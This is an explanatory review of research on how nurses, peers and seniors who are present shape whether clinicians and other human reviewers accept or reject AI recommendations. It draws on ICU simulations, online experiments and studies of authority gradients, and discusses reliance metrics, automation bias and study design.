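# How Other People Present Affect Whether Humans Accept AI Recommendations

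## Human reviewers of AI advice and the people around them

Many organisations that use AI for consequential decisions have a human reviewer accept, change or reject the system's recommendations. Most experiments on this arrangement test reviewers working alone. On a hospital ward or in a control room, other people are usually present, and they may affect how the reviewer responds to the advice.

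An intensive care doctor treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might decide to give 100 millilitres of intravenous fluid an hour, then see that an AI system recommends 200. If the nurse beside her remarks that the system has been right all week, the doctor may give more fluid than she would have if the nurse had said nothing, or if a senior colleague had been watching. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that staged a similar scene in a simulated ward, but few such experiments exist.

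The doctor is the reviewer because she has the authority to accept, change or reject the recommendation. The nurse is a third party, which here means any other person who is present, watching or sharing the task when the reviewer decides.

### Measuring acceptance

A reviewer accepts a recommendation by acting on it, whatever she feels about the system. A doctor can distrust the AI and still follow it because the ward is busy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates trust from reliance because trust guides the intention to rely on a system, but saving time or reducing workload can also lead people to rely on it.

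The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. But the reviewer might have reached the same answer unaided, so *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also reports a switch fraction. The reviewer answers first, sees the AI's advice and may then revise. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer switched to the AI's answer.

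Both good and bad reviewers can have a high switch fraction. Telling them apart requires also measuring overreliance (accepting a wrong recommendation) and underreliance (rejecting a right one). Suppose two reviewers each decide 20 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 15 and wrong on 5. Each reviewer at first disagrees with the AI on eight cases, four where the AI is right and four where it is wrong, and then switches to the AI's answer on four of the eight.

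| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Switches after first disagreeing | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Switches to a wrong AI answer | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Refusals to switch to a right AI answer | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Correct final answers | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Agreement and switching are identical, yet B ends up with four more mistakes.

Researchers also count overreliance in different ways, which makes percentages hard to compare across papers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the reviewer initially disagreed with the AI, so reviewer A's overreliance is 1 in 4, or 25%. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) show the AI's advice from the start and never ask for a first answer. They count every final answer that matches a wrong recommendation, including the one wrong answer A shared with the AI all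 along, so A scores 2 in 5, or 40%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments by Raees and Papangelis (2026), includes a formula that divides by all initial disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, which gives 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Some papers instead report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In yes-or-no tasks, relative AI reliance is one minus underreliance and relative self-reliance is one minus overreliance, with both counted over initial disagreements only.

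For doses, prices and other numbers, a reviewer can accept part of a recommendation. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final answer − initial answer) / (AI advice − initial answer)

The doctor began at 100 millilitres an hour and the AI advised 200. If she then orders 150, her weight of advice is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the AI's figure. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. The score is above 1 if she overshoots the AI's figure and below 0 if she moves away from it. It is undefined if her first answer equals the AI's. Festor and colleagues applied the formula to their doctors' prescriptions.

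When a third party also speaks, the weight of advice can't distinguish that person's influence from the AI's. If the nurse had suggested 150 and the doctor took the nurse's figure, the score would still be 0.5, and it would look like influence from the AI. Only a comparison with doctors who saw the same screen without the nurse can separate the two.

All these measures assume one recommendation and one decision. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people now often work with AI systems in conversation, where influence builds over many turns and a reviewer may use one part of an answer and discard another. They suggest tracking how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, or whether the person checks sources. Most of the evidence on third parties comes from studies with a single recommendation and a single decision.

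### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the term more broadly, for any tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They look for its causes in the user, the technical design and the organisation. A nurse at the bedside does not fit neatly into any of these three categories.

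Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks falling blood pressure because no alert has sounded. A commission error is following an automated instruction that other available evidence contradicts, as when a doctor raises a patient's fluid rate as instructed although the chart already shows fluid overload.

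In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the other half had to monitor the gauges and map without it. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of those six instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and the aid was not. The group with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly, about 89 compared with 84. Skitka varied whether students had the aid and whether its output was correct, and no third party took part.

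None of the measures in the previous section capture omission errors, because these errors occur when the aid gives no recommendation to accept. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias. A doctor who studies the chart, doubts the AI's dose and then gives in to the nurse has accepted wrong advice even though she checked the evidence.

### Evidence and approval

The doctor might go along with the nurse for two reasons. She may think that the nurse, who has been with the patient all night, knows something she doesn't, or she may want to avoid an argument. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these motives the names that psychologists still use. Under informational influence, people change their answers because they take others' answers as evidence about the truth. Under normative influence, they change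 their answers to gain approval or avoid disapproval.

Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students match the length of a line with one of three others, an easy task, while other participants gave unanimous wrong answers on 24 of 36 judgments. Students who sat face to face with the others, who were all actors, made an average of 7.08 errors in the actors' direction. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, with lights standing in for the others' answers, averaged 5.92. When the experimenters told students separated in the same way that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. The experiment did not involve AI or other automated advice.

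People who do the same task alone make fewer than one such error on average, so hiding the students from one another left most of the influence in place. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted the remaining influence as a sign that the students treated the others' answers as information. The partition was an imperfect test, because many of the students did not realise that nobody could identify their answers. The increase in the team condition is harder to explain as an effect of information, since the others' answers were no more accurate than before. Seven of the 15 team members mentioned feeling obliged to the group, and none of the students outside a team did. These were small groups of students judging lines, so the results provide little evidence of how large either influence would be on a ward.

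If the doctor yields to keep the peace, it helps to let her enter the dose before anyone comments, or out of the nurse's sight. If she yields because she believes the nurse, privacy makes no difference, but it helps to find out whether the nurse examined the patient or only glanced at the same screen. Shutting out this informational influence altogether would be a mistake, because the nurse may be right.

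AI advice on its own influences people mainly by giving them information. Deutsch and Gerard noted in passing that a person might well revise a judgment because a trusted measuring instrument gave a different reading, and they saw almost no normative influence in that. When another person is present, that person's approval or disapproval also becomes part of the decision.

When the face-to-face students wrote down their own answer before hearing the others, on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect, their errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments on AI advice had participants decide before seeing the advice. This order lets researchers see when participants change their answers, but it may also make reviewers more resistant to both the AI and their colleagues. In workplaces where the recommendation appears first, other people could influence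 reviewers more than such experiments suggest.

### Roles a third party can hold

"Other people" covers several relationships to the reviewer, and each could move acceptance in its own way.

- An adviser offers an opinion on the case or on the AI, and could raise acceptance by agreeing with the recommendation or lower it by objecting.
- A superior who endorses the AI could make a junior reviewer accept advice the junior doubts, while a subordinate who has spotted an error may not dare to mention it. The difference in rank behind both is the authority gradient.
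- A colleague who serves as an example to follow need not say anything; reviewers who see others accept the AI's advice, or override it, may do the same.
- An observer could make the reviewer check more carefully, or reject good advice so as not to look dependent on a machine. Worry about what one's use of AI tells observers about one's skill, effort or judgment is image concern.
- A fellow monitor watches the same system and could catch what the reviewer misses, though each may also put in less effort because the other is there.
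- A member of a joint decision shares the authority itself, so discussion could bring one person's doubt about the AI into the open or bury it under a majority.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. A nurse, for example, advises the doctor, watches her, works under her orders and keeps an eye on the same monitor. An experiment that only adds a nurse to the room can't show which of these roles caused an effect.

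### What an experiment has to vary

To show that a third party changes acceptance, a study needs to compare reviewers who see the same recommendation on the same case with and without that person present, preferably assigned at random. It also needs both right and wrong recommendations. In the intensive care simulation, the nurse argued only when the AI's advice was unsafe, so the study doesn't show how the same arguments would affect acceptance of good advice.

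Both kinds of advice are necessary because a change in acceptance has no value of its own. Call *p* the share of the AI's recommendations that are right. Let *a* be the change in acceptance of right recommendations when the third party is there, and *b* the change in acceptance of wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task the share of correct decisions then changes by

*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose an encouraging nurse makes a doctor ten percentage points more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right three times in four, the doctor's correct decisions rise by five points. If it is right half the time, the number of correct decisions stays the same, and if it is right one time in four, correct decisions fall by five points. The nurse has made the doctor more willing to accept advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection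 theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, treats these as two separate quantities. The calculation is more complicated for drug doses, because a doctor can reject a wrong dose and choose another wrong one, and accepting one dangerous dose may do more harm than needlessly refusing several safe ones.

In an experiment close to this design, Lu and colleagues asked 428 online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, which were right on 15 reviews and wrong on five. One group received no other advice. Three other groups also saw a second opinion from another worker, drawn from people who agreed with the AI often in one group, about half the time in another, and seldom in the third.

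Second opinions reduced overreliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, depending on how often the peers disagreed with the AI. They also increased underreliance by 0.14 to 0.22. The share of correct decisions did not change significantly. The formula shows how the smaller effect can offset the larger one. With three right recommendations for every wrong one, each point of added underreliance cancels three points of reduced overreliance. Testing only wrong advice would have made second opinions look beneficial, because it would not have measured underreliance.

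In a further experiment with 516 workers, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the same peers' judgments came from another AI model. The label did not significantly change overreliance or underreliance, so participants were probably responding to the content of the second opinion and hardly at all to its human source. But the peers were strangers whose answers had been collected beforehand, and they would not learn what the participant decided. The experiment therefore tested almost only informational influence. A nurse at the bedside who will be there again tomorrow can also influence a decision by approving or disapproving of it.

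## A colleague who argues for the AI's advice

In a simulated intensive care ward, Festor et al. let a colleague try to talk physicians out of their decisions about an AI's advice, whereas the peers in those online experiments could not argue with anyone.

### The simulated ward

Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The patient was a mannequin with a vital signs monitor and a paper chart. The same researcher always played the bedside nurse and answered questions only with standard replies. For the next hour of treatment, the physicians had to set the doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure).

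The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. They told the physicians that the system had performed well on past patients' data but that nobody had yet tried it on new patients. The unsafe doses were extreme. For a woman with infected, leaking heart valves, the safe advice was 30 millilitres of fluid an hour and 0.02 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute. The unsafe advice was 278 millilitres and 0.47 micrograms, about nine times the fluid and more than 20 times the drug.

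In every case, the physician first examined the patient, chose both doses and said whether they wanted help from a senior physician (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). The AI's doses then appeared on a screen, and the physician answered the same questions again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the AI's recommended doses. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change that last answer. The study therefore varied the AI's advice from case to case, but varied the colleague's behavior only by having the nurse argue at the end of one case.

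### Stopping unsafe advice and asking for help

Physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of safe ones. The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but according to the main text, that figure also counts about seven recommendations for which physicians asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior would most likely have rejected those seven, which is plausible with doses so extreme, but nobody answered the requests. The abstract also compares the 92% with the 29% for safe advice, which counts only stops, and this makes physicians look better at telling safe advice from unsafe than they were.

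Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. They stopped unsafe advice slightly less often, in 79% of cases compared with 83%. With escalations included, the figures are 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Neither of the last two differences is significant. The 79% and 83% figures also call for some caution, because two groups of roughly equal size with those rates can't average to the overall 83%.

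Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice. The share rose to 57% after unsafe advice. After safe advice it was 36%, not significantly different from the starting level. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to be the ones who wanted a second opinion. Festor and colleagues suggest that hospitals might let junior physicians use some AI tools only where senior advice is available.

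That safeguard could take up a lot of senior physicians' time. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is unsafe and physicians ask for help as often as they did in the simulation. They would make about 36 requests per 100 cases, and on average fewer than one of those would concern the unsafe recommendation. Most requests would come from physicians who were unsure about the patient anyway, so a request would give the senior little warning that the dose was dangerous.

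### What the nurse argued

The nurse had two scripts and used whichever one contradicted the physician. Each made three arguments.

| Subject | To a physician who would stop the AI | To a physician who would let it run |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | The AI has seen thousands more patients than we have | It may never have seen a patient like this one |
| New technology | There is no point in having it if we don't use it | We don't really understand how it was made |
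| Legal risk | The family might see that we went against the AI | The family might see that we followed a computer over our own judgment |

Two physicians, both junior, reversed their decision to stop an unsafe recommendation, and the other 36 kept their answers. According to the abstract, the nurse persuaded physicians to change their dose 5% of the time, but that result measures changes in the decision to stop the AI, and a physician can change a dose without changing that decision. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's advice, and the unsafe advice shifted vasopressor doses too, even though most physicians said they would stop it. The nurse may have influenced some doses without changing anyone's decision to stop the AI, but the paper doesn't report whether that happened.

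The nurse persuaded two of the 38 physicians, a very small number from which to estimate a rate. Festor and colleagues report that 95% of physicians held firm, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 103%, although a share can't exceed 100%. The equivalent interval for the share the nurse persuaded runs from −3% to 13%. These impossible values come from the formula, known as the Wald interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. This works when the results of repeated experiments would scatter evenly around the true rate. When the true rate is close to zero, results can fall much further above it than below, and the formula doesn't account for that.

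An exact interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, avoids the problem. It includes every true rate at which the chance of two or fewer successes in 38 and the chance of two or more are both above 2.5%. That range is about 1% to 18%, so the nurse's true success rate could be anywhere from negligible to nearly one physician in five.

Even this interval mixes two situations, because not all 38 physicians heard the case for the AI. If they answered this case as they did the unsafe cases overall, 31 or 32 had decided to stop the AI and heard the nurse defend it. Two of them changed their minds, or 6% of 32, with an exact interval of about 1% to 21%. The other six or seven would have let a dangerous dose go ahead, and the nurse objected. None of them changed their minds, even though the nurse was right. With so few people, the true success rate of such objections could still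 be above 40%, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a bedside colleague to correct a reviewer who has accepted bad advice.

Both persuaded physicians were junior, but that could be chance. In a group split evenly by seniority, two people picked at random would both be junior about a quarter of the time. Juniors may also yield more readily to the AI with no colleague involved. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images and then saw an AI's answer. When the two differed, professors switched to the AI's diagnosis in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. Most of those switches were improvements, since the final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where clinicians accepted the AI's answer.

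The scripted nurse never mentioned the patient when arguing. The nurse gave only general reasons to trust or distrust the AI, plus a warning about blame that could equally support accepting or rejecting its advice. A real nurse might have noticed that the patient's breathing was getting worse, and a physician would have good reason to take that seriously. The lack of such details probably made the scripted nurse easier to resist.

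The legal warning had some basis. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, US laypeople, German laypeople and German physicians judged the decisions of a fictional physician. On average, they rated rejecting AI advice 0.44 points less reasonable than accepting it, though the gap depended on whether the advice matched standard care. An extreme dose doesn't match standard care, so a physician who refused one would probably face less legal risk. The tool's status could also matter. One doctor quoted in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* thought following a widely used, well-regarded system could help in a legal defence, but following one still under trial would not. The simulated AI was closer to a system under trial.

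### How far the result travels

By the time the nurse spoke, the physicians had prescribed twice and then stated whether they would stop the AI. People defend positions they have already taken. Deutsch and Gerard saw this in students, who made far fewer errors under group pressure when they first wrote down their own answers. On a real ward, the nurse might speak while the physician is still reading the screen and has no decision to defend. The simulation did not include this earlier moment, when the nurse would probably have more influence.

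Rank also favoured the physician, because nurses carry out physicians' orders and a physician can more easily ignore a nurse than the reverse. Scientific American reported a real dispute in which the senior person took the AI's side. An AI system had flagged a patient for sepsis, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told a bedside nurse named Hart to give her intravenous fluids. According to a fuller extract in the AI Incident Database, Hart had seen that the woman had a dialysis catheter and that her kidneys could not keep up, so the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

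Hart resisted a superior because he had evidence from the patient that the alert had not taken into account. A single account can't show how often nurses in his position give in, and magazines are less likely to feature those who do. But it does show the kind of pressure missing from the simulation, where the physician faced no consequences for refusing the nurse.

The size of the errors matters too. Physicians looked at the AI's screen more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but they did not look back at the chart or the patient's monitor any more often. Many of them may have seen at a glance that the dose was absurd. A dose that was 30% too high would be less obvious, and a physician who was unsure about it might give more weight to a colleague's reassurance. The extreme doses make the experiment a good test of whether people can resist an argument for advice they know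 to be bad, but most harmful AI advice is probably harder to recognise.

All three of these features suggest that the nurse's success rate was lower than a colleague's would be on a real ward. But the study had no comparison group, so the rate could also overstate the nurse's influence. Every physician made the decision with the nurse in the room, and the researchers did not test the effect of simply asking some physicians again whether they were sure. A few people change their answers whenever they are asked twice, so one or both of the persuaded physicians might have done the same after a prompt on a screen. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a single group of 38 and describes the unsafe advice in some detail but doesn't mention the nurse's challenge, which the published paper presents as one of two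 primary objectives.

Physicians on a ward can also turn to several people before they look at an AI recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the gaze of 19 physicians in the simulation suite and listed this among the things the setting could not reproduce. They point out that the same features of a real hospital would make it very hard to give every physician the same experience.

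A better test could keep the ward setting and randomise whether the nurse stays silent, supports the recommendation or objects. The wrong advice would be only moderately wrong, and the nurse would speak before the physician decided. With a success rate around 5%, such a study would need several hundred physicians, which may have discouraged researchers from running one.

### Other doctors' doses

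A reviewer can also see a colleague's opinion as a number on a screen. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 sepsis cases each on a computer. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's details. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's doses, or an AI's doses with an explanation. Each doctor experienced all four conditions, with different patients in each. The study varied the source of the advice but never showed peers' doses and AI advice together.

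The researchers compared each set of prescriptions with those of doctors who had seen the same patient without advice. Fluid doses differed by an average of 70 millilitres an hour when doctors had seen peers' doses, 90 when they had seen the AI's and 85 when they had seen the AI's with an explanation. Only the two AI differences were statistically significant (p = 0.87 for the peer difference). Vasopressor doses showed the same pattern.

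Some of the 70-millilitre shift would have appeared without any advice. The measure treats a change in either direction as positive, so ordinary disagreement between doctors adds to the total instead of cancelling out.

Nagendran and colleagues describe the AI as the stronger influence, but they caution that the two kinds of advice were not directly comparable, so the result may not mean that doctors listen to AI more than to each other. The peers' doses were real prescriptions and differed in size from the AI's, and a recommendation further from what a doctor would have done anyway can shift the dose more. The two averages differed by only 20 millilitres, while the standard deviation around each was more than 80.

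Peers can also influence clinicians without changing the dose they choose. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in sepsis cases, one participant had decided against giving fluids and felt reassured to see that most other clinicians had done the same. Measuring changes in dose would miss this influence, although a more confident doctor may be less willing to reconsider later. Some doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study liked the idea of seeing both sources at once. Doctors in training rated its usefulness 2.98 out of 5, compared with 2.39 among consultants.

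### A second opinion next to the AI's

*Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, found too little research on what happens when human and AI advisers agree or disagree. Lu and colleagues did study this in their film review experiments, which varied only the second opinion. Second opinions reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance. A further analysis of the first experiment separated reviews where the peer agreed with the AI from those where the peer disagreed.

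The table converts the regression results into probabilities for a typical participant and a typical review. It uses the peers who agreed with the AI most often overall.

| Chance of following the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Peer disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

Disagreement had a large effect, about as strong when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Agreement never increased acceptance. When the AI was wrong, participants were less likely to follow it if the peer agreed with it than if they saw no peer. This may be because watching peers contradict the AI on other reviews had made them more doubtful of it in general. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that people use the overall rate of agreement as a shortcut for judging the AI and put little effort into deciding who is right in each case.

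If this carries over to workplaces, a colleague who disputes an AI recommendation has more influence than one who endorses it. An endorsement can't raise acceptance much when people already follow the AI about 80% of the time. In the simulated ward, by contrast, the nurse was speaking to physicians who had just decided against the AI, so an endorsement could have changed many decisions, but it rarely changed their minds.

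Whether routine second opinions improve decisions depends on how often the AI is right. With the peers in the table, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. Those effects cancel out when the AI is right about two-thirds of the time. Second opinions should improve decisions when the AI is less accurate than that and worsen them when it is more accurate, provided that people and their peers keep behaving in the same way. Organisations are unlikely to deploy a system that is wrong in a third of cases, so for most of them second opinions would do more harm than good unless accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting correct advice. In the second experiment, accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

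### Asking only when in doubt

In a third experiment, with 336 online workers, Lu and colleagues gave some participants a button that revealed a peer's answer, so they could decide when they wanted another view. If participants could tell which reviews the AI was likely to get wrong, they would press the button mainly on those and avoid most of the misleading disagreement.

Of the people who could see peers who usually agreed with the AI, 31 used the button at least once. The researchers matched each of them with a similar person in the group that had no button. Those who asked accepted 47% of wrong recommendations, compared with 61% for their matches, and their underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, but the difference was not significant. When peers seldom agreed with the AI, asking reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

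These comparisons are weaker than they look. About two-thirds of participants never pressed the button, and those who did had less education and less programming knowledge on average. Matching can correct for differences that a survey records, but not for others, such as curiosity or diligence. Comparing everyone who had the button with everyone who did not, as the random assignment allows, shows that underreliance rose and overreliance did not fall significantly. People were also not very good at choosing when to ask. Those who used the button to see high-agreement peers pressed it on 51% of the reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% of those where it was right.

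*Beyond AI advice* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, examines a different approach, in which a rule settles the decision. A person and an AI first judge the case independently. If they agree, their shared judgment is the decision, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. Across 10 datasets, including medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them accept or reject it. According to the paper, this is because people can't tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice well enough to benefit from having the choice.

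This procedure brings in the second person only when the first person and the AI disagree, which saves the effort of a second opinion when they agree. But if the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the second person never sees the case. The first person also gives up the final say and the chance to hear a colleague's reasons. Those reasons mattered in Hart's case because he had seen the catheter.

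## Seniors and subordinates

Hart had to contradict his superior before his evidence could have any effect. The authority gradient makes this hard. Frame (2018), who advises doctors on risk, traces the term to aviation in *Finding your voice*. He describes a junior doctor who fears that a child with chickenpox is developing life-threatening complications. The doctor tells a senior colleague but gives way when the colleague tells him to send the child home, and the child dies that night.

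### How a doubt gets lost

Suppose a senior doctor is about to prescribe the dose an AI system recommends, and the junior beside her notices that the patient's kidneys are failing. The senior is the reviewer and the junior is the third party. The junior first has to decide whether he has found a real problem. He has two reasons to doubt himself, because the senior knows more than he does and the AI's recommendation matches her decision.

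Next the junior weighs the risks of objecting. KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, lists several barriers to speaking up, including an assumed hierarchy, the fear of being wrong and the fear of embarrassing oneself or others. Silence seems safer, because seniors are usually right and a junior who says nothing about a correct dose comes to no harm. He may only hint at his concern, for example by reading out the latest kidney result. A hint doesn't commit him to saying that the dose is wrong or oblige the senior to reconsider it. If she takes the lack of an objection as agreement, she goes ahead believing that both the AI and a colleague support her.

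If a senior rejects a correct recommendation, a junior who would have accepted it has the same reasons to keep quiet. Speaking up is slightly easier for him in one respect, because he can point to the AI instead of contradicting her on his own judgment alone.

### Trainees facing a superior's mistake

Several experiments, none involving AI, have given trainees a superior who is plainly wrong. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students each helped an actor playing a physician put a breathing tube into a mannequin. The actor kept failing, refused to stop and brushed off suggestions while the mannequin's simulated oxygen level fell.

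Thirty-eight students (64%) challenged him directly, for example by telling him to stop. The other 21 never did, although Violato and colleagues report that every student realised the patient was in danger. Those 21 still made, on average, four suggestions or questions and read out the oxygen level five times, about as many remarks per minute as the other students made. One told the physician that an oxygen level of 74% was "a little low". Another remarked that the tube looked the wrong way round.

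The actor also had a line saying that the outcome was ultimately his responsibility. All 21 students who never challenged him heard it, and some almost stopped trying afterwards. But 28 others heard it and challenged him successfully. One of them replied that everyone was responsible for the patient. The researchers did not test what happened without the line, so its effect is uncertain.

In about half of the simulations, another actor played the patient's distraught sister, who questioned both the student and the physician. When she was present, 25 of 29 students challenged the physician, compared with 13 of 30 when she was absent, although the researchers had expected the distraction to make challenges rarer. Most of the difference came from the respiratory therapy students (17 of 20 compared with 6 of 20). The sister's presence seems to have made students more willing to contradict the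 physician even though she had no medical rank, perhaps because her distress made the danger feel more real or because they were ashamed to do nothing in front of her.

The overall rate suggests how much a senior can safely infer from a junior's failure to object. Suppose that one in ten of the recommendations she is about to accept is wrong. If the junior noticed every error and always objected, every recommendation he left unchallenged would be right. If he notices every error but objects plainly to only 64% of them, about 4% of the unchallenged recommendations are still wrong. If he notices only half of the errors and objects plainly to 64% of those, the figure is 7%. In that case, the senior may believe that two people have checked the dose, but the second check has removed less than a third of the risk.

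A friendlier superior may not be enough to make subordinates challenge bad decisions firmly. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, randomly assigned 34 trainees to an actor playing either a strict or an open consultant anaesthetist during a simulated airway emergency. The consultant made clearly wrong decisions, which trainees had four opportunities to challenge. Their best challenges received a median score of 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one (p = 0.06), on a six-level scale that starts with saying nothing and moves up through hints and questions.

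With so few trainees, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from openness. But openness clearly didn't solve the problem, since about three-quarters of trainees in each group didn't make a direct challenge, which Violato and colleagues defined as the top two levels of this scale.

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, found something similar with a more troubling order. A supervisor told anaesthesia trainees to give blood to a patient who, for religious reasons, had refused transfusions under any circumstances. Most complied, and most did not question the order even when their team had no strict hierarchy.

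Trainees would probably find it harder to object if an AI system agreed with their superior, because they would have to dispute two opinions. The errors would also often be harder to recognise. But trainees in a simulation know that their silence can't hurt a real patient, so some of them might speak up more readily on a ward.

### The next person up

A junior may follow someone other than the most senior person present. *Observational Study of Conformity in Yet Another Medical Learning Environment* (2023) describes 42 pairs, each a medical student and a first-year resident, who treated a simulated patient. About ten minutes in, a supervising physician entered, made a doubtful suggestion about the diagnosis or treatment, and left. Sixteen pairs (38%) acted on it. In every pair, the student did whatever the resident did. One student began removing her protective equipment on the supervisor's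 advice but stopped when she saw the resident keeping theirs on.

The paper suggests that the person one step above may exert more pressure than the person at the top. That is possible, but the residents also led most of the cases and the students rarely proposed a diagnosis or treatment, so some students may have had no opinion of their own to give up. The study didn't vary the supervisor's advice or include pairs who heard none, so some of the 16 might have made the same choice without it. The study also didn't involve AI.

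If the same pattern holds for AI advice, students may still copy a resident who trusts an AI system even after the hospital persuades its consultants to question it. Profession also matters. Kaba (2016), in *Group Conformity in Interprofessional Teams*, found that nursing students felt more pressure than medical students to go along with others' incorrect readings of vital signs.

### Acceptance by rank without a third party

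Juniors and seniors may respond differently to AI even when nobody else is involved. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) varied whether clinicians saw an AI's diagnosis and did not include a third party. Professors who disagreed with the AI switched to its diagnosis less often than residents did.

That comparison combines good and bad advice. The paper doesn't report overreliance and underreliance separately, but its counts give a possible range for each. The AI was wrong on five of the 100 images, so the three professors together saw 15 wrong answers. They accepted two of these after first disagreeing and correctly rejected another 11, so their overreliance was between 2 in 15 and 2 in 13. The same reasoning gives the other ranges in the table.

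| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Overreliance, among initial disagreements | 13–15% | 20–26% | 36–53% |
| Underreliance, among initial disagreements | 21–24% | 6–10% | 15–18% |
| Correct with the AI | 90% | 94% | 87% |

The professors resisted wrong advice better than any other group, but they were also the least likely to accept correct advice. Because the AI was right on 95 images, they made more errors by rejecting its correct advice than they avoided by rejecting its wrong advice, and they scored lower than the senior residents. A professor who overruled a resident for accepting this AI's advice would have corrected some errors and introduced others.

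The comparison is fragile, because it rests on three professors and five wrong answers. Clinicians also gave their AI-supported diagnoses three months after their first ones, so some changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Other research doesn't show a consistent effect of experience. *An integrative review on the acceptance of artificial intelligence among healthcare professionals* (Lambert, Madi and colleagues, 2023) covered 42 studies. In two of them, junior physicians were more open to AI than their seniors, but two others found that use of such systems increased with experience.

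### When the senior has a view of the AI

Evidence on how a senior's opinion of an AI system affects juniors comes mainly from interviews. Huang, George and colleagues (2023), in *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, interviewed 30 physicians at a hospital in Vellore, India, and 15 at an infectious disease centre in Singapore. The researchers described an AI tool that would recommend antibiotics and asked what would affect its use. They did not vary the advice or the people around the physician, and no physician had to accept or reject a recommendation.

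A few physicians at the two sites said that colleagues would influence whether they used such a tool, and that seniors would matter more than peers. A medical officer in Singapore said that if a senior clinician did not want to follow the recommendations, a junior had no choice, because the junior neither made the final decision nor carried most of the legal responsibility. This is the clearest account of a senior's refusal constraining a junior, but it comes from one person discussing a tool that was not yet in use. In Vellore, by contrast, seniors said they would encourage juniors to use the tool if they used it themselves.

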